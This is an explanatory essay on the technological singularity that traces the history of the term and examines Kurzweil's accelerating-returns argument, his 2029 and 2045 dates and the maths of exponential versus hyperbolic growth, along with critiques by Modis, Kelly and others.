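# Singularity or Explosion of Novelty: Kurzweil's Accelerating Returns and the Limits of Forecasting

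## What do "accelerating returns", "singularity" and "event horizon" mean?

The technological singularity is a supposed future transition, usually tied to machines more intelligent than any person, after which human affairs would no longer follow familiar patterns. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology improves exponentially and expects the singularity around 2045. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole because it is hard to see past. Other writers accept that change is fast and getting faster, but describe it as branching outward like an explosion, into ever more kinds of technology, mind and way of life, rather than running towards a single point that we cannot see past. Their positions and reasons differ, and they do not form a school.

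This disagreement is partly factual and partly about terminology. "Singularity" and "event horizon" come from mathematics and physics, where they mean quite different things, and the people who applied them to history did not all borrow the same meaning.

"Accelerating returns" is Kurzweil's own phrase and is easier to define. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sets out the "law of accelerating returns" as Kurzweil stated it in 2001. An evolutionary process uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. The "returns" are what the process yields, such as speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power. Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into a process as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself increases. He counts biological evolution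 as one such process and technology as its continuation. The law is a generalisation from history, not a law in the physicist's sense. It describes a rate of progress and does not by itself include a singular event.

### Where the words came from

In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote about "singular points" in human affairs, where a tiny cause has a large effect. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes his image of someone standing on a watershed between two valleys, where an imperceptible deviation determines which valley he ends up in, making prediction impossible. One of Maxwell's examples was the little spore that blights all the potatoes. His singular points don't involve a quantity going to infinity or a boundary that hides what lies beyond it.

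The modern usage of "singularity" traces back to a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in his 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. They had discussed how accelerating technology and changes in the way people live seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, instead of heading steadily to infinity. Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase is not enough to tell whether von Neumann had this technical meaning in mind.

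In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could presumably do the same again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later quotations drop that condition. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. His term describes growth in the amount of intelligence, not in the number of different kinds of thing in the world.

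Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's machine with von Neumann's word. By his own account, he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His first printed piece on it was an opinion column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his list in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column's key passage, reprinted on the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* page, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that writers who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

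The image in that passage is of the *centre* of a black hole, not its edge. Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the argument at length in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the text of a talk to a NASA-sponsored symposium. This essay does not contain the event-horizon comparison that people sometimes trace to it. Two versions circulate online, the symposium text and a lightly edited one, *Technological Singularity*, and neither contains the words "event horizon" or "black hole". Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". He also used the images of an avalanche that a small thing can set off and, in the symposium text only, a shock wave in a flowing gas that draws closer as the flow passes a critical speed.

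It is unclear who first moved the metaphor from the centre of the black hole to its edge, but Stewart Brand (1999) did so in *The Singularity*. He credited Vinge with applying the astrophysical metaphor to human events, then placed what may happen decades from now beyond an "imagined event horizon", where people treat it as unknowable and not merely unknown. By 2014 Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* credited Vinge with an analogy to the failure of physics at the singularity "beyond the event horizon of a black hole". This is a fair summary of the 1983 column, except that the column doesn't mention the event horizon.

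Kurzweil's books made both terms much more widely known. He set out the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), gave the 2045 date and the event-horizon comparison in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and kept the same dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

### What a physicist means by them

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving an answer. If you divide one by smaller and smaller numbers, the result grows without limit, and when the divisor reaches zero there is no result. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry describes this as a graph that veers off towards infinity and ceases to give meaningful results. When this happens in a physical theory, physicists usually doubt the theory and assume that something it leaves out takes over before the infinity is reached.

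The best-known singularity is the point at the centre of a black hole. When a sufficiently massive star runs out of fuel and collapses, its gravity can become so strong that nothing escapes, including light. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the star's matter is then crushed towards infinite density at that point. Brand quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that at the singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down".

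The event horizon is a surface some distance from the black hole's centre, marking where escape becomes impossible. For a non-rotating black hole with the mass of the Sun, it would lie about three kilometres from the centre. General relativity still works there and gives definite predictions about a traveller who crosses. If the black hole is big enough, she notices nothing special at the surface, but after a finite time by her own watch, tidal forces tear her apart. Someone far away never sees her cross and gets no report of what she finds, but can still work out the black hole's mass, electric charge and spin from the orbits of nearby objects.

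In physics, a singularity is a place where the theory fails, while an event horizon is a boundary that hides what lies behind it, though the theory still works there. If a transition in history resembles a singularity, existing models stop applying and everyone needs new ones, including the people living through it. Vinge's 1993 definition takes this view, describing the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded". If the transition resembles an event horizon, the old regularities may hold throughout, but people who have not yet crossed it cannot see what lies beyond. The blog post *the technological singularity definition* (2016) uses this second analogy, saying that nobody can foresee what follows superintelligence (a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field), just as nobody can see into a black hole before crossing its edge.

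The event horizon comparison is rather odd if taken literally. Forecasters never receive signals from the future, whether from next year or from 2045. They use trends, theories and knowledge of how things work, and physicists use the same tools to describe what lies beyond a horizon without seeing it. The future would be as unpredictable as the metaphor suggests only if those tools failed. The horizon comparison therefore depends on an unstated claim about the singularity at the centre, where the tools do fail.

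A second mismatch is that outside observers all agree on where a black hole's event horizon is, but Brand's own version of the metaphor has no such fixed edge. He imagined a society in which some people move so far ahead with the newest technology that those behind lose sight of them, and the world makes sense only to those near the front. This is better called a *prediction horizon*, meaning how far ahead a given observer can forecast better than chance. It depends on the observer and moves when they do, like the horizon at sea.

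### The claims that get mixed together

Vinge gave more than one account of what defines the singularity. His 1993 essay was about what will exist. He wrote that superhuman intelligence was the singularity's essence, and that without it the world would only get a glut of technical riches. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of early predictions, he focused instead on what anyone can know, saying it was called a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

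The philosopher Nick Bostrom pulled these apart in 1998, in a published discussion of Vinge's essay. He found three separate claims under the one word:

- **Verticality**: technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence**: minds far more capable than human ones come into existence.
- **Unpredictability**: people today do not know much about the world afterwards, and cannot come to know it.

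Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but that it was unclear whether all three were part of the definition of the singularity. If the first two came true and the third did not, we could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past each other.

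Even granting verticality and superintelligence, Bostrom doubted unpredictability. He forecast, for instance, that a superintelligence would begin colonising space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That forecast may be reckless, but one can consistently believe that superintelligence is coming and hold fairly definite beliefs about what it will do.

Sandberg drew slightly different distinctions at about the same time. In his *transcension*, people use augmentation, or copy their minds into computers, to become something completely different and unknowable. His *inflexion point* is the moment when progress is fastest, after which it slows down. His *prediction horizon*, also called the Wall, is the date after which things get too strange for present-day people to predict or understand. Sandberg thought transcension the most dangerous of the three because saying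 that nothing about the world afterwards is predictable tends to end discussion.

Anyone who uses "singularity" to mean an inflexion point expects acceleration to stop. *The Singularity*, on Sandberg's Transhuman Page, attributes this definition to the FAQ of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists active in the 1990s. The same page reproduces a joke glossary entry that defines the singularity as a black hole in the Extropian worldview, with gravity so intense that "no light can be shed on what lies beyond it".

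By 2009 Sandberg's list had grown to nine meanings. The additions included a crisis caused by rising complexity, a shift to a new form of organisation, and literally infinite progress in finite time. He noted that few if any people find the last of these plausible, and complained that some critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume everyone who says "singularity" means this. He judged the major groupings to be accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted the field into three schools along much the same lines.

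| What the claim is about | Bostrom's name | Closest item in Sandberg's early list | School, in Yudkowsky's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speed of change | Verticality | Inflexion point | Accelerating Change |
| Minds beyond the human | Superintelligence | Transcension | Intelligence Explosion |
| The limits of foresight | Unpredictability | Prediction horizon | Event Horizon |

The rows match only roughly. For example, an intelligence explosion is a process, and superintelligence is a possible result of that process or a slower one. Transcension also involves a good deal of unpredictability.

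Yudkowsky also argued that the schools conflict when stated strictly. Kurzweil extends his trend lines past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. If Good is right, progress should then accelerate well beyond those trends, and if Vinge is right, nobody should be able to predict its course past that point. One can accept Good's view without Kurzweil's. Muehlhauser (2012) argues that if people create human-level AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion, and his argument does not assume that technology follows exponential trends.

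People still use these terms in different ways. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that AI had already taken the world past the event horizon. In July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity", and described it as one continuous exponential with no decisive tipping point. In Bostrom's terms that comes closest to verticality. Altman uses "event horizon" for a line that people have crossed while still seeing where they are going, which keeps very little of the physicist's meaning, or Vinge's.

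### Two kinds of fast growth

*Exponential growth* has a constant doubling time. If something doubles every ten years, it is four times as large after twenty years and about a thousand times as large after a century. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is still finite on every date, however distant.

In *hyperbolic growth*, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity on a particular date. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into twenty years. The formula has no value at the twenty-year mark, which makes that date a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Real quantities do not become infinite. Sandberg cites researchers who read such a point as a warning that some other process will take over and the pattern will change. His example is world population, whose growth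 fell away from the hyperbolic pattern in the 1970s.

Kurzweil's law is of the first kind. Even with his second loop, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, the quantity stays finite on every date. His curve therefore has no mathematical singularity in 2045 or any other year, and he has to get the 2045 date from something other than the curve's shape.

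## How does Kurzweil get from faster computers to a singularity in 2045?

Kurzweil derives the date from his claim that computing gets cheaper at a predictable and increasing rate. He estimates how many calculations per second a human brain performs and works out when machines will match it. He then works out when the machines produced in a single year will be a billion times as powerful as all the human brains now alive, and arrives at 2045. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* already contained most of this reasoning, but not the date.

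### Technology that builds technology

Kurzweil's argument starts with evolution. On his timeline, the first steps of life took billions of years, the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new animal body plans) took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* emerged in hundreds of thousands. Then people began using each generation of tools to make the next. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a major change took a century or two, and by 2000 only a few years. Computers are his clearest example of tools being used to make better tools. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but engineers now use computers to work out much of the next design.

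Kurzweil concludes that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years. If the doubling time stayed at exactly ten years, the twenty-first century would contain about 14,800 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the twentieth century about 14. Kurzweil gives higher figures, 20,000 and 20 to 25, because he thinks the doubling time is getting shorter. The ratio between the centuries is roughly a thousand in both cases. But nobody has a unit for a "year of progress", so these figures only restate the assumption of doubling in a more striking form.

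Individual technologies reach their limits, and Kurzweil's law accounts for this. He calls a method of solving a problem a *paradigm*. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a reissue of three older essays, says that each paradigm follows an S-curve: slow growth, then very fast growth, then levelling off as the method nears its limits. As it levels off, investment shifts to possible successors, one of which is usually already in use in some niche. For example, engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them smaller and still hold the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

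Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every two years, covers only the fifth. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Each paradigm follows an S-curve that starts near the top of the previous one, and together these curves form the long exponential.

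But a chain of S-curves does not necessarily produce exponential growth. If each new technology added the same amount of performance as the last, the total would rise in a roughly straight line. Exponential growth requires each one to multiply performance by a similar factor and to arrive on time. Kurzweil expects this because he thinks the process draws on resources that are "relatively unbounded": the growing power of the tools themselves, and a supply of new options from human ingenuity and changing markets. Rabbits that reach a new continent eventually run out of food, but he thinks technology will meet no comparable limit this century. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, and expects that limit to matter within a couple of centuries.

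Kurzweil also thinks the overall trend is easier to predict than any single invention. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he compares it to a gas, where nobody can predict the path of one molecule but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because a gas contains an enormous number of molecules obeying known laws, while computing has been through only five paradigms.

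The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who has spent much of his career fitting S-curves to data, objects in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that a series of small S-curves usually sits inside a larger one, which also levels off. Italian railways spread in three waves, and chemists discovered the stable elements in four, but both processes came to an end. In *there will be no singularity extended*, Modis (2011) adds that growth slows between one curve and the next.

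Kurzweil answers, in a part of his 2005 book headed "The Criticism from Malthus", that the larger curve will flatten, but too long after the singularity to matter. He and Modis therefore agree that growth has a ceiling but disagree about how far away it is. Their disagreement is hard to settle from the data because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential in its early stages. Modis has also had trouble judging where a curve will flatten. In a 2012 chapter, he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of the population to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, then pause. By 2023, about two thirds of the world's people were online.

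### The equations

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model of computing. It uses these quantities:

- *V* is computing power, in calculations per second per unit of cost.
- *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers.
- *t* is time, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants.

The first assumption is that computing power is proportional to knowledge. The second is that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers help people design the next ones:

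*V* = *C*₁ × *W*

d*W*/d*t* = *C*₂ × *V*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *k* × *W*, where *k* = *C*₁ × *C*₂. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so *W* is its starting value times e^(*kt*), and *V* grows in proportion to *W*. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by *k*, so if *k* is 0.35 per year, computing power doubles about every two years.

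Kurzweil's data showed faster growth than this. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and the points curved upward. Performance for the money had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2000. To account for this he added *N*, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. The second equation becomes:

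d*W*/d*t* = *C*₂ × *N* × *V*

If spending starts at 1 and grows at a rate *g*, the growth rate of knowledge is *k* × e^(*gt*), which keeps rising, instead of a constant *k*. Solving the equation gives *W* as its starting value times e raised to the power (*k*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1). This is a *double exponential* because the exponent itself contains an exponential. The table compares flat spending with spending that grows at 5% a year, when *k* is 0.35 and computing power starts at 1.

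| Years elapsed | Computing power, flat spending | Computing power, growing spending | Doubling time, growing spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 33 | 94 | 1.2 years |
| 20 | 1,100 | 167,000 | 0.7 years |

The solution Kurzweil printed is slightly different because of an algebra mistake. His formula simplifies to a constant raised to a multiple of *t*², which grows faster than an ordinary exponential but is not a double exponential. The mistake doesn't damage his argument, since his assumptions do lead to double exponential growth.

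The assumptions matter more. Kurzweil calls the first one conservative, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects instead of adding up. The second is more questionable, because it requires a given amount of computing to yield the same amount of new knowledge however much people already know. Suppose discoveries get harder to make, so that the rate of knowledge growth is proportional only to the square root of computing power. With flat spending, computing power then grows with the square of time, and a further hundredfold gain takes nine times the time already elapsed. The model shows that growth is exponential if computing keeps producing knowledge at a constant rate, but it gives no reason to expect that rate to stay constant.

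Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, also disputes the double exponential. He points out that Kurzweil finds a double exponential only when he divides performance by price. Modis thinks that performance and price each follow an S-curve, one rising and one falling. The ratio of two such curves can climb steeply for a while without being a double exponential, and can even grow more slowly than a simple exponential. He thinks Kurzweil should fit the two curves separately before taking their ratio.

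Modis also objects to the correlation coefficients that Kurzweil prints beside his fitted curves, because a high coefficient does not mean that the curve is the right one. In his 2012 chapter, for example, Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to US gross domestic product. By a standard statistical measure, the S-curve's error was about a third of the exponential's.

### Matching the brain by 2029

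To turn the growth of computing into dates, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how many calculations the brain performs per second. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶. In the 2005 book he used 10¹⁶, and noted that some estimates were around 10¹⁴.

He then needed to know when that much computing would be cheap. The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data is:

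calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 this gives 10⁻⁵ calculations per second, or one in a little over a day. For 2000 it gives about 2.5 billion per second, and for 2023 about 10¹⁶. Kurzweil therefore expected, in his 2001 essay, that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of a human brain around 2023. In his 2005 book he moved the date up to 2020.

Kurzweil says his exact estimate of the brain's computing power hardly matters, and on his curve that is correct. If the brain needs a hundred times less computing, the date comes only about six years earlier. But that holds only if the curve is right, since on a flatter curve the same factor could shift the date by decades. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, Kurzweil's own later data fell two orders of magnitude short of the 10¹⁶ he had forecast.

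Kurzweil calls fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient", because a machine also needs what he calls the software of intelligence. His plan was to get that software by reverse-engineering the brain. In 2005 he reported that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year and that researchers had working models of a couple of dozen brain regions. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and both the hardware and the software for human-level intelligence by the end of that decade, which is where the 2029 date comes from.

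Kurzweil also argued that the brain's design was simple enough to copy. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetition, and he estimated that it would compress to 23 million, a small fraction of the size of Microsoft Word. The brain is far more complicated than that, but he attributed the extra complexity to random wiring that experience later prunes and reinforces. The genome's size limits how long the starting instructions can be, but it doesn't show that anyone could work out from them how the finished brain thinks, which Kurzweil admitted was not yet known.

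Kurzweil bases his hardware date on a fitted curve, but he has no similar basis for his software date, because no equation links the resolution of a brain scan to an understanding of what it shows. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to get from one to the other. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass as human by 2029. If he wins, the machine probably won't have been developed the way he described, since the leading AI systems of the 2020s came from training large neural networks on data rather than from copying a scanned brain.

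### Why 2045 and not 2029?

Kurzweil sees human-level AI as only a precursor to the singularity. Machines can copy a skill such as French to each other in seconds, while each person has to learn it from scratch. Machines can also redesign themselves, and he places the singularity at the point where progress becomes too fast for people without enhanced brains to follow. In 2001 he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium.

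Kurzweil's calculation of the date does not include this self-improvement. He puts the combined capacity of the human race at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. That figure stays roughly fixed, while machine capacity keeps growing and overtakes it around 2030. By the mid-2040s, on the 2005 book's projections, $1,000 buys that same 10²⁶ calculations per second. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing at that price, it adds 10³⁵ calculations per second each year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil judged this change profound enough to call the singularity, and so chose 2045.

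The threshold of a billion times human capacity is a choice, since the curve does not change at that point. With the 2001 formula and the same trillion dollars, machines reach a million times human capacity in about 2042, a billion times in 2049 and a trillion times in 2056. Making the threshold a thousand times lower or higher therefore moves the date by only about seven years, which helps Kurzweil's case. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he told the writer Kevin Kelly that his metaphor for the singularity was the event horizon, not a point of infinity.

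Kurzweil's calculation leaves out self-improvement, which creates a tension in his account. If machines redesign themselves ever faster after 2029, as he expects, progress should outpace the old price trend and reach the billionfold mark well before 2045. But the mark should come later if the price trend has already weakened, unless self-improvement makes up the difference. *Halfway to the Singularity* projects that $1,000 will buy at most 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045, and more probably between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶. Even 10¹⁹ is ten million times less than Kurzweil's 2005 forecast requires.

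The billion also has two meanings. In 2005, Kurzweil used it to compare the raw calculating capacity of the machines built in one year with that of all human brains. In the version that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes, people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the machines. A count of calculations cannot establish this second claim, because what enhanced people can do does not necessarily grow in proportion to their computing power.

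Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates and still relies on the falling price of computation. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, however, it avoids the kind of quantified predictions that filled the earlier book. In a June 2024 interview with the *Guardian*, Kurzweil spoke of expanding intelligence a millionfold by 2045, a thousand times less than before. He kept the date despite the smaller figure, which suggests that it no longer depends closely on the original calculation. *Machines of Loving Grace* still gives 2029 and 2045 as his dates, and he does not appear to have revised either date in 2025 or 2026.

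### Who chose the milestones?

The history of computing covers little more than a century, so Kurzweil supports his claim that acceleration goes back to the beginning of life with a chart of major events, from the first cells to the internet. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line. He used fifteen lists from different sources to counter the suspicion that he chose events that fit.

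Modis recognised the lists because he had collected them himself for two articles on the growth of complexity. In his 2006 review, he explained that there were originally fourteen, and that he had said in print that two of them were not independent. One had arrived without dates, which he filled in, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Both were influenced by the other twelve lists. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average Modis had made of thirteen of the others.

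One of the twelve independent lists was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted on the internet and that later disappeared. Only the list from the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" gave dated events from the big bang to the twentieth century. Most of the others came from specialists who covered the period they knew, so the number of events in any era depends partly on how many specialists wrote about it.

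Modis raised a simpler worry in 2012, while playing devil's advocate against his own data. People remember recent events better than distant ones. Someone had told him he should have included Facebook as a milestone, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of it in a thousand years. If the importance of events fades with time, the milestones on any list will cluster near its author's own time, and Modis thought this could be enough to explain the whole pattern.

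He nevertheless used the data to make a forecast. He pooled 302 events into 28 clusters, the last being the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He assumed that all the clusters were equally important, and defined importance as the amount of change an event brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The shorter the gap, the greater the change. An exponential and an S-curve fitted the past about equally well but gave very different futures:

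- On the exponential, the next milestones were due in 2009, 2015 and 2018. By 2022 there would be a new one every six days, and less than a year later the amount of change would be infinite.
- On the S-curve, the next milestone was due in 2033 and the one after that in 2078.

Modis's exponential measures growth per milestone, not per year. Each gap between milestones is about half the previous one, so growth over calendar time is hyperbolic. Unlike Kurzweil's computing curve, it has a true mathematical singularity, which did not occur when predicted. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that none of the three milestones appeared and suggests that the one due around 2033 may be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

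This is decent evidence against extending the milestone chart, but Modis's test has the same weakness as his data, because somebody has to decide what counts as a milestone. An enthusiast could count the neural network breakthroughs of the 2010s and claim that one milestone came roughly on time. The absence of milestones every six days is harder to explain away. The result also doesn't affect the 2045 date, which Kurzweil calculated from the price of computing, not from the chart.

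Kurzweil disputed one part of Modis's method. Modis treated shorter gaps between milestones as a sign of greater complexity, but Kurzweil pointed out that complexity sometimes falls between milestones, as it did in the mass extinctions. Modis replied that extinctions make room for new species, so complexity is higher than before by the next milestone. This exchange doesn't address the complaint about the sources. Modis, who collected the fifteen lists, counts only twelve as independent.

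### Plotting whatever is about to peak

The computing data are much better than the milestone data because people can measure prices and speeds. But it is unclear why anyone should treat computing as the measure of progress in general. The LessWrong post *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking by not mentioning plenty of technologies that have broken his law.

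Alexander Chislenko, a writer on technology and the future, offered an explanation for this kind of selection in 1998, in the same discussion of Vinge's essay that Bostrom took part in. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever quantity is about to peak, because it is the most exciting trend of the moment. First they watched world population. When its hyperbolic growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed, they turned to expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for that one quantity's explosion, and people forgot that they had recently been just as excited about another. Chislenko recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

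If Chislenko is right, a steep curve is weak evidence that growth will continue, because people chose to plot it at its steepest. Vinge agreed, but replied that computing deserved special attention because more powerful computers, unlike more people or more energy, plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrary choice, but it doesn't show that computing will keep growing when growth on the other curves slowed. It also makes the argument depend mostly on the link between computing power and intelligence.

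Chislenko doubted that link. If researchers can model the intelligence of a small insect now, he wrote, then a million times more memory and speed will give them "a lot of very fast insects" unless they also find better designs. Vinge, who took this problem seriously, imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why the singularity never came. Their explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under that rule, exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in what computers can do, and Kurzweil's double-exponential growth produces only exponential growth.

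Vinge did not believe Murphy's Counterpoint was true, but he would bet on it if engineers went on building large systems by deterministic methods. He thought the singularity was likelier if they began to get results from powerful hardware by non-deterministic methods closer to biology. Large neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, fit his description of non-deterministic methods much better.

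## Does an accelerating curve contain a threshold?

Kurzweil's computing curve is finite at every date, so any threshold on it must be a level of computing that matters for some reason outside the curve. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in 2006 that there was no threshold. Kurzweil replied that May, and the two agreed on more than their tone suggests.

### Kelly and Kurzweil in 2006

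In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, Kelly argues largely from charts. If you plot something that doubles every ten years on ordinary axes, the line runs nearly flat and then rises steeply at the right-hand edge. The last ten years account for half its height wherever the chart stops. If you extend the chart by thirty years, the old steep section looks nearly flat and a new one appears at the new edge. On a logarithmic scale, the line is straight. Kelly concludes that people living through exponential growth will always think the singularity is about to arrive. If Benjamin Franklin had charted progress in 1800, he would have expected it in 1800. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later and still called the singularity an illusion.

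Kurzweil conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is "not a discrete event", but he argued that equal doublings can have very unequal effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, also in three doublings, and the consequences were far greater.

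Kelly is right about the shape of the curve, and Kurzweil is right that the level can matter. But the level matters only relative to something that isn't growing as fast. A network of eighty million nodes had a greater effect than one of eighty thousand because the number of potential users had barely changed. To find a threshold, we need to know about the people and institutions the technology affects, and the curve doesn't show this. The threshold also need not be sharp. Nobody can name the year the internet became transformative, so it would be odd to expect more precision about the singularity Kurzweil predicts for 2045.

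Kelly and Kurzweil also argued about Kurzweil's chart of milestones, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. The chart stopped some decades before the present, and the blogger Kevin Drum had extended its line to the present day. Kelly took the result to show that the singularity was happening now, and would have seemed to be happening now at almost any time in history. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid", and he was right. Suppose the milestones happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, each half as long ago as the one before. These points make a straight line on the chart. If the line continues, the tenth halving falls about a year ago and the eighteenth within the past two days. A logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so the line can hold infinitely many milestones before the present. They pile up at whatever date the person drawing the chart counts back from.

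Kurzweil's rule is that a trend can be extended only if time is plotted on a linear scale and new technologies are available to sustain the trend. The rule also limits how he can use his own milestone chart, which he said was meant only to show that acceleration had occurred. Kelly mistook the straight line on that chart for exponential growth, which looks the same at every date. A straight line there means hyperbolic growth, which looks different depending on the date.

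### Why only some curves have a date in them

A single equation covers both kinds of growth:

d*x*/d*t* = *k* × *x*^(1 + *e*)

Here *x* is the growing quantity, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the initial pace. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the growth rate, *k* × *x*^*e*. As *x* grows, this rate stays constant if *e* is zero, rises if *e* is above zero and falls if *e* is below zero.

Let *x* start at 1 and *k* be 0.02, or 2% a year. With *e* = 0 the solution is e^(0.02*t*), where the letter e is the usual mathematical constant, 2.718, and *x* doubles every 35 years for ever. With *e* = 1 the solution is

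*x* = 1 / (1 − 0.02*t*)

and *x* doubles at years 25, 37.5 and 43.75. At year 50 the denominator is zero and the formula has no value. For any *e* above zero, *x* becomes infinite at year 1/(*e* × *k*).

| Value of *e* | Years until *x* = 2 | Years until *x* = 4 | Years until *x* = 8 | Years until *x* = 1,000 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 41 | 100 | 183 | 3,062 | Never |
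| 0 | 35 | 69 | 104 | 345 | Never |
| 0.1 | 33 | 65 | 94 | 249 | Year 500 |
| 1 | 25 | 37.5 | 43.75 | 49.95 | Year 50 |

On the exponential, the growth rate is 2% at every date, so an observer can't use it to work out how far along the curve she is. On the hyperbola (*e* = 1) she can, because the growth rate rises from 2% at the start to 4% when *x* has doubled and 20% when it has grown tenfold. The time left until the singularity is one divided by the growth rate, which gives 50 years, then 25, then 5, so observers at different times all calculate the same date. On this curve, an observer like Franklin in 1800 would have measured slower growth and put the singularity far in the future. Kelly's claim that the singularity is "always near" is therefore true only of exponentials.

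In practice, it can be hard to tell the two curves apart. With *e* = 0.1, the first doubling takes 33 years instead of 35, and few historical records are good enough to show the difference. Yet the curve with *e* = 0.1 becomes infinite in year 500, while the exponential never does. The physicist Sean Carroll (2024) also says on his podcast that a finite set of noisy data may not be enough to tell whether growth is exponential or heading for infinity in a finite time.

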